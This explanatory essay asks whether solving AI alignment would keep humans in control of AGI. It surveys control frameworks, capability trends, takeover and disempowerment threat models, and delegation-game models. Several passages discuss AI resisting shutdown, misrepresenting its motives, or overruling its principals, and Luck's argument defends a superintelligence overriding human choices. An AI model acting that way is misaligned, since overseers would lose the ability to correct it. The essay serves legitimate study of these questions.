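# Would solving AI alignment keep humans, or their enhanced descendants, in control of AGI?

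## What "solving alignment" and "staying in control" mean

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence pursue what people want it to pursue. Much of the concern behind it is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly all of that work. AGI that does what humans want may turn out to leave humans in control, but the definition of alignment doesn't guarantee this, because someone can have a perfectly loyal subordinate and still have very little say in how things go.

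If researchers solve alignment, AGI will do what the people directing it intend. Would humans then keep control of AGI and of their own future? If ordinary humans could not, could their enhanced descendants? Enhanced descendants are future people with abilities well beyond today's range as a result of embryo selection, gene editing or other biological means.

Suppose a company's board hands its operations to an AI that carries out every order faithfully. It never lies to the directors or hides money, and it would stop as soon as they told it to. Over some years it comes to run the purchasing, pricing and legal work, and does all of it better than the staff it replaced. The directors still meet every month. They read the AI's summary, look at the options it drafted, and approve the one it recommends, because its last forty recommendations worked out. By now none of them can explain how the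 firm makes its money, or what would break if they chose differently.

The directors have formal control, which is the right to decide. It is much less clear whether they have effective control, which means actually determining what happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small real case of the same gap. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of their pro-democracy movement. A generative AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan when someone asked it for a rhyming phrase. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval, and some of them signed without opening the attachments. The case is muddled because the slogan itself was reportedly added later, without another round of approval, but the company had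 a procedure for rejecting promotions and it didn't stop this one.

### What would count as solving alignment

People use "solved" to mean at least three things. The most modest is that an AI is shutdownable, meaning it stops when someone tells it to and does not try to prevent the stop. Intent alignment is more demanding and means that an AI tries to do what its principal (the person or body it acts for) wants. Value alignment means that an AI pursues good outcomes by human values, whether or not anyone instructs it.

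An AI can have one of these properties without the others. A shutdownable AI can still do the wrong thing until somebody notices. An intent-aligned AI that works for an embezzler will help with the embezzling. A value-aligned AI would refuse, but the same disposition could lead it to overrule a principal it judged mistaken, or to resist a shutdown it judged harmful. So value alignment might succeed completely and leave no human in control of anything important.

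Intent alignment is closest to what many researchers are aiming for. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, Patel (2026) summarises the plan as a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it. Intent alignment is also the version that makes the question of control hardest to dismiss, since an AI that takes orders looks like what a person in control would need.

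All of this concerns one AI and at most one principal. In a society with many AIs, a landlord's AI and a tenant's AI can each be faithful and still keep undoing each other's work. Chin and colleagues would call this a failure of horizontal alignment, which is between parties at the same level, as opposed to vertical alignment, which is between a subordinate and whoever it serves. Training might fix vertical alignment, but it is hard to see how training alone could decide what the landlord owes the tenant. Making a society of AIs serve everyone involves many such questions.

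The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, offers a definition for superintelligence with four parts:

- **Safety** means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which rogue AIs end up as the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. An AI has gone rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or misrepresenting its motives.
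- **Benefits** means that people have access to the main good things superintelligence could do for them.
- **Creation** means that they have actually built superintelligent agents.
- **Elicitation** means that they can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

Anyone who achieves all four has solved the problem. People who never build such agents have "avoided" it, and people who build them but can safely use them only for limited work, such as mathematics, have "handled" it. Carlsmith thinks either group might still reach Benefits by another route, such as biologically altered humans.

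The definition deliberately leaves a lot out. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power to AIs as a loss of control. The board in the example made a series of handoffs, which are deliberate transfers of decisions from humans to AI, and these don't count as failures because no AI went rogue. The Benefits condition requires only that some humans could put the superintelligence to good use, so a totalitarian regime that has it and uses it badly still meets the condition.

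Carlsmith also sets aside several stricter standards. "Safety at all scales" would require that people could safely progress to the most powerful AI agents possible. "Fully competitive safety" would require them to do so while keeping pace with extremely incautious rivals, which leaves almost no room to spend extra time and money on caution. "Permanent safety" would rule out loss of control forever, and Carlsmith suspects that people who seek it are trying to control the future too tightly. Solving the problem in his sense would not guarantee safety even for the next few decades. One developer could solve it while a rogue AI is already loose somewhere else, or while holding too small a share of the world's power to change the outcome. He grants that under heavy competition, solving it isn't "enough on its own".

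So little is required because whoever solved alignment would have safe, superintelligent help with the remaining problems, including the next generation of AI, coordination between rivals and the choice of what to do next. This is probably the best short argument that alignment would settle most of the question. It depends on the help arriving in time and on people asking for it. In a competitive world, it also depends on something like the strategy-stealing assumption, the premise that humans with aligned AI can gain as much lasting influence as unaligned AI with equal resources.

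### What counts as being in control

Carlsmith's Safety condition concerns what AIs refrain from doing, whereas Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set attainable goals, revise them and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be inevitable, so nobody controls the sunrise. Success can't come from luck either, so someone who wins a lottery without cheating wasn't in control of winning. The definition doesn't require people to give orders to AI, so someone might live well, and on their own terms, among machines they don't command.

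Chin and colleagues give four conditions for control. Whoever is in control must be able to keep setting goals, and to reset them when circumstances change. There must be a working control loop that repeatedly senses what is going on, decides what to do, and acts. There must be what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough to handle whatever happens. A weak heater fails this test in a blizzard, as does a powerful one whose thermostat takes only one reading a year. Finally, where the work passes through parts with goals of their own, like the drivers of a delivery company, pursuing those goals must also advance the goals of the whole.

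By itself, intent alignment supplies only the well-fitting parts. The company example shows how the rest can fail even when nothing is wrong with the AI.

The loop is the most obvious problem. Chin and colleagues draw on a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, roughly that a good decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it manages. The AI has such a model of the business, and the directors don't. They know the firm through summaries that may be entirely honest but that they can't check. So the AI in effect makes the decisions, though the directors still approve them.

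The board has lost variety in a similar way. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do, and only the latter helps when something goes wrong. The firm can do more than ever, but the board will only do what the AI recommends, because nobody is left who knows how to do anything else. The loss of control over goals is less noticeable. Chin and colleagues warn that when firms adopt strategies an AI proposed, their stated objectives can drift from what they actually value without any single decision looking wrong. This is partly because AI consulting tools tend to optimise whatever is easy to count, such as revenue growth or market share.

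This seems to give the AI too little credit. A capable, aligned AI adds a great deal of variety, and directors who asked it to teach them the business would presumably get excellent lessons. It can help with every one of the conditions if its principal wants the help. But the principal has to decide what to want, because if the AI decides that too, the goals are no longer clearly the principal's.

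The conditions also conflict with each other. Rules that keep a subordinate obedient usually limit what it can do. If its principal loosens them, it can handle more situations, but its goals may change as new options open up. A company board that insists on approving every purchase its AI makes keeps close control, but it loses much of the speed it was paying for and will move more slowly than a rival whose board approves none. Arguments about gradual disempowerment start from pressures like these. In this scenario, humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, even if no AI seizes power.

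None of this requires absolute control, which Chin and colleagues say no one has, if only because everyone who delegates gives something up. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. Chin and colleagues also define control separately for each goal, using a function f(g, s) that returns yes when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. Someone is in control of g if they have a system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. The board might therefore control whether the firm stays solvent but not what it sells. Whether that loss matters depends on which goals the directors cared about.

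### Control by whom?

It is clear whose control is in doubt in the case of a company, but less clear in the case of "humans". Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no central authority and no stated objectives; its goals emerge from billions of people and their institutions through culture and markets. So "humans stay in control" might mean that each person can direct their own life, that humanity as a whole can still choose and revise its direction, or only that the people giving the orders are human.

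That last reading is very weak. It allows for power concentration, in which a few humans keep control and the rest lose it, and this could happen even if every AI involved were perfectly obedient. Voters keep a government roughly aligned with themselves because they can remove it, but a government can also constrain its voters, and Chin and colleagues worry that AI will most help those who already have power. Control can also be lost without anyone else gaining it, including the AI. If thousands of firms rely on the same few AI models and those models fail together, all the firms lose control at once.

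A further question is whether humans ought to have any control, and if so, how much. Carlsmith thinks AIs may well be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and that if they are, most methods of keeping them in line would raise disturbing ethical problems. That worry applies much more to control over AI than to control in Chin and colleagues' sense, which is one practical reason to distinguish the two.

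### How capable AI is, and why some researchers have relaxed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. Length means how long the task takes skilled people, and METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on a set of mostly software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes and Chan, 2025) put leading models at around 50 minutes in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot had the horizon doubling every four months, and the update, which adds tasks that would take humans far longer, finds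 some abilities still growing exponentially. Models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. So these models are not yet AGI, though they have become much better at well-specified technical work in under two years.

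According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can run unattended, and the human in the comparison is more like a new hire than someone who knows the codebase. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its then-current set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The trend looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but one plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found the tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

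AI is also speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at the developer Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

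Over the same period, some alignment researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, who cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. One of their reasons is that models pick up a working grasp of human values from enormous amounts of human writing, which few people expected when the leading systems learned by playing games against themselves. The other is that progress has come in small steps, so researchers can make mistakes and correct them.

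Many of their colleagues are not reassured. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He also gave a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nothing slows development.

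The optimists have become more confident that AI will do what people want, but they aren't claiming that human control is secure. The question of what comes after alignment may never arise if they are wrong. If they are right, it will arise soon, and much of how things go for humans will then depend on the aspects of control that alignment doesn't settle.

### What the evidence can show

Nobody has yet observed an aligned AGI, so all the evidence is indirect. Conceptual arguments can show that two things people equate are separable, as obedience and control are in the company example, but they give very little idea of how often the two would separate in practice. Formal and economic models can show more exactly what follows from a set of assumptions, for instance about how fast machines replace labour or who owns the machines, but those assumptions may be false even if the derivation is correct.

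Experiments are the best way to find out whether relying on AI causes people to miss errors or lose skills. However, they test today's AI, mostly with small stakes and over short periods. Observing AI in use shows how people ordinarily behave when the stakes are real, but it is very hard to tell a loss of control from sensible delegation. For example, a board that approves everything an AI recommends may be helpless, or it may be getting excellent advice. Political cases show how people behave when they gain new power or stop needing other people's cooperation, but there are few such cases and none involves AGI.

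Geneticists can estimate how much a given method of enhancement might add to ability within the range that exists today, but estimates beyond that range are extrapolations. Even a reliable estimate would not show whether more ability is what the people in the boardroom lacked.

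## Conceptual arguments: would an aligned AI leave humans in control?

The simplest reason to expect alignment to keep humans in control is that an aligned AI would be a tool. A crane is far stronger than the builders who use it, but it doesn't threaten their control of the building site. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a version of this argument from the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. They grant that people might find it nearly impossible to control a much more intelligent system that was trying to escape. But they argue that people design these systems and choose their goals, and that more intelligence is no threat in an AI that "only strives to help us achieve our own goals".

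In full, the argument goes something like this:

1. An intent-aligned AI has no aims that compete with its principal's, so it is an instrument.
2. A more capable instrument lets its user achieve more of what they want.
3. Someone who can achieve more of what they want has more control.
4. The principals are humans.
5. Therefore, the more capable intent-aligned AI becomes, the more control humans have.

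The definition of intent alignment more or less guarantees that the AI has no competing aims, but there may still be no clear fact about what the principal wants. In Yampolskiy's example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it thinks they could use the exercise. Each of the first three responses could be an attempt to do what the passenger wants, and so could the gym trip if the passenger keeps complaining about being unfit. The ambiguity hardly matters with a car, because the passenger can correct it, but it matters more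 when the principal wouldn't recognise a misreading or would notice only years later.

The claim that better instruments achieve more seems fairly safe. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, divides control into several aspects, including whether a thing follows one's wishes, whether one understands it, and whether one can monitor it, intervene, and change or stop it. Intent alignment by itself provides only the first, and making an AI shutdownable adds the ability to stop it. Understanding and monitoring depend partly on the person. Still, Nyholm counts giving directions to a willing chauffeur as indirect control over where the car goes. A passenger can reach the airport without understanding engines, but ignorance becomes a problem if they can't check whether they have arrived.

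The inference from getting what one wants to being in control is much weaker. A small child with devoted parents gets food, toys and outings but controls almost none of this. A principal whose AI suggests most of the goals could end up in a similar position. Having human principals also does little to help most people if there are only a few principals.

The instrument argument works well when someone has fairly definite goals and can tell whether the AI has met them, as with curing a disease. It works less well for planning a city for the next fifty years, because people mostly find out what they want from a city by arguing about it and living in it.

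### An AI that doesn't need to ask

A similar argument about value-aligned AI leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. An AI that reliably does what is good has a reason to consult people only when their answer would improve what it does next. As it gets better at predicting their answers, it learns less by asking. If they would answer badly, asking makes things worse unless the AI ignores the answer. So the better such an AI becomes, the less it needs anyone's instructions.

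A value-aligned AI would leave many decisions to people, perhaps most of the ones they cared about, because it would know that they value being consulted. But it would do so only as far as it judged this to be good, much as a parent lets a child choose between two coats, so the AI would have the final say.

Yampolskiy thinks that this conflict between human command and safety is unavoidable. People give contradictory, careless and malicious orders, so an AI that obeys them will sometimes do harm, and an AI that overrides them has taken charge. He writes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". One of his proofs is the paradox that a perfectly obedient AI, if ordered to disobey, fails to obey whatever it does. This is true but seems to prove very little, because a human servant couldn't carry out that order either, and would presumably ask what their employer meant.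 More generally, Yampolskiy argues that complete safety can't be combined with complete control. He accepts that people could give up some of each and still have a very useful system with limited risk.

His point about malicious users is harder to dismiss. If an AI refuses to help a poisoner, it is no longer fully at the service of its user, and ordinary users lose some freedom too. But people can give up control over particular orders and still control the rules. For example, a bank's owners remain in control when their software stops a manager from moving clients' money into a private account, because they chose that rule and can change it. People would lose control over the rules as well if the AI decided what those rules ought to be, which a value-aligned AI might well do.

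### The Queen's Dilemma

The mathematician Murfet uses a chess example, the Queen's Dilemma, to describe how a human might lose control to a partner on their own side. An AI plays White against a human and a second AI, who play Black together. When the human rolls a six, they may only move the queen or pass. Otherwise the AI partner moves any piece it chooses, including the queen. The human wants to win and tells the partner to put winning above everything else.

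The partner plays much better than the human, so to the partner the human is mostly a source of errors. It can't predict when a six will come up, but it can plan for one by keeping the queen boxed in, where a bad move does little damage. The human can still make any legal move, but there are few of them and none matters much. The human keeps formal control of the queen but loses effective control, even though the partner has followed its instructions exactly.

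A commenter replied that the human wants to play as well as win, and a perfectly aligned partner would take that into account. Either the partner would give up some chance of winning to let the human have some control, or "winning" would already include the human's wish for agency, and the human would have nothing to complain about when the partner played to win. If the partner isn't perfectly aligned, the game has three players with different aims, and the human has some leverage because they can threaten to play badly on purpose whenever they roll a six. The partner could lock up the queen, but it would then be playing without a queen against an opponent who has one, so it might prefer to bargain.

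This seems right as a point about perfect alignment. Suppose Black wins 50% of its games if the partner boxes the queen in, and 40% if the human can play freely. A human who would give up more than ten percentage points for free play should get it, so an aligned partner would leave the queen alone. Murfet sees no fundamental problem with a machine that gives him just enough leeway to "screw up the game just right", although he isn't convinced that he knows how to include agency in the goal of winning.

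Even then, the human has their freedom because the partner worked out how much of it they wanted. White is an AI too, and if both AIs improve while the human doesn't, each human move hurts Black's chances more. Free play might eventually lower those chances from 50% to 5%, and someone who was happy to give up ten points might not give up forty-five. The queen would then be in a box even though the partner was perfectly aligned and the human chose freely. This needn't happen against a weak opponent, since a stronger partner could then make up for more of the human's mistakes. So how much agency people keep under aligned AI may depend a lot on how strong their opponents are.

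Murfet also worries about imperfect alignment. He thinks people probably can't know whether an AI is completely aligned. If most AIs have learned to work around human error, even a small shortfall in alignment could matter a great deal, because it would push them all in the same direction.

### Which kinds of disempowerment remain

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes three ways humans could lose power to AI. Domination means AIs have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build flourishing lives. Disenfranchisement means humans lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales mostly has in mind AIs that seize power and don't care about human flourishing, so the risks look rather different once AI is aligned.

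Power over other people can be legitimate. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. Bales thinks AIs might coerce people in order to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Such AIs would have to be strong enough to overpower humans, but weak enough to still need their labour or fear their interference. An intent-aligned AI would have neither motive for coercing its own principal, but it might have both for coercing everybody else if its principal did.

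In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) objects to even a friendly AI having the power to interfere in human choices. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. For example, a kind owner's pets may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it.

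Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a superintelligent AI even if it only carried out what they had decided, as an executive does for a legislature. He says citizens are free under a government only if they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it, and he doesn't think people could overthrow a superintelligence. A guarantee that it would never want to harm them wouldn't change his conclusion, because they would still depend on what it wanted.

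Sparrow allows that an AI which *couldn't* act against human interests would leave people free, but he doubts that anyone could build one. Solving alignment might come fairly close to producing such an AI. People can get rid of a superintelligence if it is shutdownable, so his argument seems much weaker against that kind of AI than against a value-aligned one that would resist a mistaken shutdown. But the off switch is only useful if people can do without the AI, and nobody will press it if hospitals would stop working within a day.

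Incapacitation is the least likely of Bales's outcomes for people who have an aligned AI acting for them. They should find it easier to get food and shelter, and probably to do most of the other things they care about. People with no AI acting for them could still lose out, for instance if other people's AIs bought up the resources they needed.

Disenfranchisement is the hardest to rule out. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Here he relaxes his usual assumption and lets the AIs care a little about human flourishing and autonomy. Value-aligned AIs, which would care much more about humans, could plausibly do the same. Intent-aligned AIs would need their principals' agreement, but the principals might give it gradually, through individually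 sensible decisions. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment, since the humans would be doing well. He also thinks outcomes this extreme require very powerful AI, and that the arguments for expecting such AI are still speculative.

### Options that nobody has thought of

An AI far above human ability would have options that no human had considered, and it isn't clear what following a principal's wishes would mean for those options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer points out that humans can't give an example of an option they couldn't think of. He instead supposes that ants have somehow aligned humans, who now do what the ants want as the ants understand it, and he tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans.

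In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, which they find deeply satisfying. They never develop science, so when disease hits the colonies they don't know what to do. In another, the humans are free to get as much satisfaction as they can from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals next to the colonies, and sometimes spear them too late.

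Other memoirs describe attempts to prevent this by restricting the humans. The humans may study whatever they like but do only their usual jobs, or give the ants information but not act, or act only in ways an ant would recognise. They can identify the fungus that is killing the ants but can't explain it to them. They can at most lead infected ants away from the colony. They aren't allowed to use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

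Under looser restrictions, the humans protect the ants much better, but the ants play almost no part in it. In one case, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and otherwise do as they see fit. To protect the ants, which don't know what a planet is, they have covered Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that certain ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, and the narrator is helping to build the spaceship.

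Conitzer doesn't find any of these arrangements fully satisfactory, but suggests that many alignment researchers may have a more modest kind of AI in mind. Such an AI might be smarter than everyone but still able to explain itself to people who made enough effort, or it might surpass humans mainly in speed or engineering. He isn't confident that people could learn to understand everything important, noting that most people still find quantum physics unintuitive after a century. He also assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are, so his argument doesn't cover enhanced descendants.

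The analogy may also exaggerate the problem because people, unlike ants, can ask for things in general terms. "Don't let us die of disease, including diseases we've never heard of" covers a drug that nobody has imagined yet. Patients have given doctors roughly that instruction for centuries, and they keep control of the goal even though they have little control over how doctors pursue it. General requests help much less with questions like whether to live at nearly the speed of light, where someone has to guess what people would want if they understood the choice.

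### When people can't follow the reasons

Patients can at least see whether they got better, but according to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, people might be unable to judge even the results of decisions made by a superintelligence with political authority. He argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens have to be able to follow the reasons for a decision, judge how it turned out, and contest it. Rost considers a superintelligence with a limited constitutional role, which humans can override and must periodically reauthorise. He assumes it is at least minimally aligned, meaning that it tries to do its job.

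Rost separates reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw it. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending, was hard to assess because its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret, but it was a simple statistical model that people could have understood. Rost thinks a superintelligence would be useful because it reasoned in ways people can't.

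He compares it with a central bank. The bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators with staff economists can check whether it is meeting its inflation target, question its officials, and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. With a superintelligence, all three checks would weaken together, because each requires someone who can independently judge the AI's performance.

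The best defence of such an authority is that people may not need to understand its reasons if they can see that life has improved. Rost takes this seriously, but people would still need to compare the results with what would have happened otherwise, and the AI may have changed too much of the world for anyone to tell. It may also be the only one able to judge whether the official measures of success still reflect what people care about.

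An obvious objection is that Rost takes his standards from democratic theory, so rule by AI was bound to fail them. He reasonably replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards; central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. But his conclusion still depends heavily on the AI's reasons being beyond human understanding. He admits that if they were merely hidden, better tools might solve the problem of legitimacy. An aligned AI would presumably also try to explain its reasons, and people can often check an argument they would never have found themselves.

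Perhaps people could avoid the problem by using AI only for advice. In the COMPAS case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the program but not to let it determine a sentence. Rost thinks this works because the judges can still think about the case for themselves. The directors of the AI-run company no longer can, and a legislature could end up in the same position through ordinary votes. If an AI did its first job well, legislators would have good reason to vote to give it another, and eventually they might have little left to decide.

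### Should human control be permanent?

Some people want humans to keep control for now, but not forever. Patel suggested to Christiano that it wouldn't be a good world if AIs were still slaves in a hundred years. Christiano agreed that nobody should want a world with a billion humans and "a trillion slaves who would prefer revolt". He also didn't want to throw humans away and start afresh with machines. He would like people to have a long time, perhaps whole lifetimes with the technology, to think about what they want before they accept anything very different.

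An aligned AI presumably wouldn't want to revolt, but it isn't obvious how much that helps justify keeping it under human control. If someone raised a child to enjoy serving them, the child's happiness would be a weak defense. The comparison applies to AIs only if they have interests that matter morally, and nobody knows whether they do.

Nyholm thinks the value of control depends on what is being controlled. Many philosophers regard self-control as a virtue, while complete control over another person is wrong. If an AI is something like an extension of its user's agency, controlling it may be a form of self-control and good in itself. Complete control over a humanlike robot at least symbolises mastery over a person, which Nyholm thinks could be bad or in poor taste. AGI is an awkward case because the more it can do without its user, the less it looks like part of them and the less comfortable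 it is to treat it as a mere instrument.

Another argument for a handoff doesn't depend on AIs' interests. If an AI were more competent and better motivated than humans, human control would mostly mean worse decisions. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people in Sparrow's sense, but denies that this has to be bad. He imagines that humans, corrupted by luxury and afraid of losing it, decide to attack every alien civilisation that has superintelligence or is close to building it. An AI that can act against human interests stops them, but if their AI can't, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. Luck thinks the AI that stops them is clearly better, and that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody being able to interfere for the right reasons. He adds that anyone who objects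 to a friendly superintelligence merely because it would dominate people should also hope that God doesn't exist.

The example works because Luck has stipulated that the AI is right. People deciding on a real handoff would have to judge an agent much cleverer than themselves, and Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. Conitzer thinks it matters a great deal whether objective moral facts exist. If they do, a superintelligence is probably more likely than humans to discover them, so trusting it makes more sense. Without them, mistakes in how people specified its goals become harder to avoid. But moral facts might not be very reassuring, and Conitzer asks what people would do if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with lizards.

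Someone could accept most of these arguments and still want humans to be in charge for the next few decades. Humans who keep control can hand it over later if the case for doing so improves, but they may be unable to take it back from a superintelligence. That is a strong reason to wait, though not a decisive one, because people in command of very powerful AI could also do something irreversible in the meantime, as they do in Luck's story.

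## Formal models of people delegating to AI

In a story about a chess queen who ends up boxed in, it is hard to tell how much of the lost control comes from delegation and how much comes from the author's choices. A formal model also depends on its author's assumptions, but the author has to write them down, so other people can change one and check whether the result still holds.

### Two cars and two passengers

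Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model people who delegate decisions to AIs that interact with each other. Each person (the principal) delegates completely to one AI (the agent). The agents choose strategies, which together determine the payoffs for every agent and principal. An agent's payoffs can differ from its principal's, for instance if a self-driving car prioritizes speed but its passenger likes the scenery.

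In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn (route A) and a beachfront road (route B). A car gets 6 for A and 2 for B, but loses 3 if both cars take A and 2 if both take B. Sourbut and colleagues give the passengers tastes of their own. Suppose instead that each passenger has exactly the same payoffs as their car:

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | Average |
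|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Car 1 does better for its passenger by taking the autobahn, whatever car 2 does. Its passenger gets 3 instead of 2 if car 2 also takes the autobahn, and 6 instead of 0 if car 2 doesn't. The same is true for car 2, so both cars take the autobahn and sit in traffic. The passengers average 3 when they could have averaged 4, although neither car has misunderstood or disobeyed anyone.

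If the cars tossed a coin for the autobahn, each passenger could expect 4 on average, so both should favor this. But the car that lost the toss could break the deal and get its passenger 3 instead of 2, so the agreement only works if the cars can commit to it. If they met every morning, they could take turns. Highly capable AIs might be very good at making such deals, but that is a different ability from doing what one's own passenger wants.

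### Measuring alignment and capability

Sourbut and colleagues measure four things separately. Individual alignment is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. The same preferences can appear on different scales, since someone with payoffs of 60 and 20 makes the same choices as someone with 6 and 2. So they first standardise each set of payoffs by subtracting a constant (the average payoff, in their simulations) and dividing by the overall size of what remains. Individual alignment is then

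IA = 1 − ½ m(û − u)

where û stands for the principal's standardised payoffs, u for the agent's, and m for a norm, which measures the size of the difference across all outcomes. In words, alignment is one minus half the distance between what the principal wants and what the agent wants. It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite.

Suppose a passenger doesn't mind traffic, and gets a payoff of 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront whatever the other car does. With the norm from the simulations, this passenger's alignment with the car is about 0.69, even though the car always picks the route the passenger prefers. The score is below 1 because the measure includes disagreements about every possible outcome, even those that capable agents would never bring about. The measure therefore keeps what an agent wants separate from how well it plays.

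Individual capability is the fraction of the available payoff that an agent gets, given what the others do. If the other car is on the beachfront, the autobahn is worth 6 and the beachfront 0, so a car that chooses between them at random gets 3 on average and has a capability of 0.5.

Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are. It depends on how far each agent's preferences are from those of an imaginary agent that wants the best total for the group, with more weight given to agents with larger payoffs. The two cars score about 0.35. Collective capability measures how much of the loss from self-interest the agents avoid. It is 0 if the cars both take the autobahn and 1 if they toss a coin and always honour the result. If the loser honours it half the time, the average is 3.5 and collective capability is 0.5.

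The loss in the car example is fairly mild. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost as large as the whole range from the worst payoffs to the ideal ones, even with two perfectly aligned and individually capable agents who have two actions each. Making the agents' preferences similar doesn't solve this. In one family of games, collective alignment approaches 1 as the number of actions grows, but the loss still approaches the whole range.

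If the agents are also perfect at cooperating, the outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning no principal could do better without another doing worse. But it may not give the principals the highest total. Suppose passenger 1 is on the way to hospital, so all their payoffs are ten times larger. Their car still counts as perfectly aligned, because standardising removes the scale. The cars' own payoffs are 6 and 2 whichever passenger gets the autobahn, so they have no reason to favour passenger 1. Yet the passengers average 31 if passenger 1 gets it and 13 if passenger 2 does. Even perfectly aligned agents therefore need some way to decide whose needs matter more.

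The main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the principals fall short of their best achievable average. The limit rises as agents become more misaligned, with each agent's misalignment weighted by how much its principal has at stake, and as agents become less capable, individually or collectively. It also includes a term for mismatched scales like the one in the hospital example. A second result limits the gap between the best achievable average and the ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome. This gap depends on collective alignment. In the car example, the best achievable average is 4 and the ideal is 6, and better AI can't close the gap because both passengers want the autobahn to themselves.

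In their simulations, Sourbut and colleagues generated 25 random games for each setting, with about ten outcomes per game. They held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals did better as any of the four rose. Alignment made more difference than capability, which they attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser. In another test, with 100 random games of each size, they found that alignment was much easier to estimate from observed behaviour than capability was. These results are reasonable evidence that the measures behave as intended, but random games may not resemble the situations that AIs will face.

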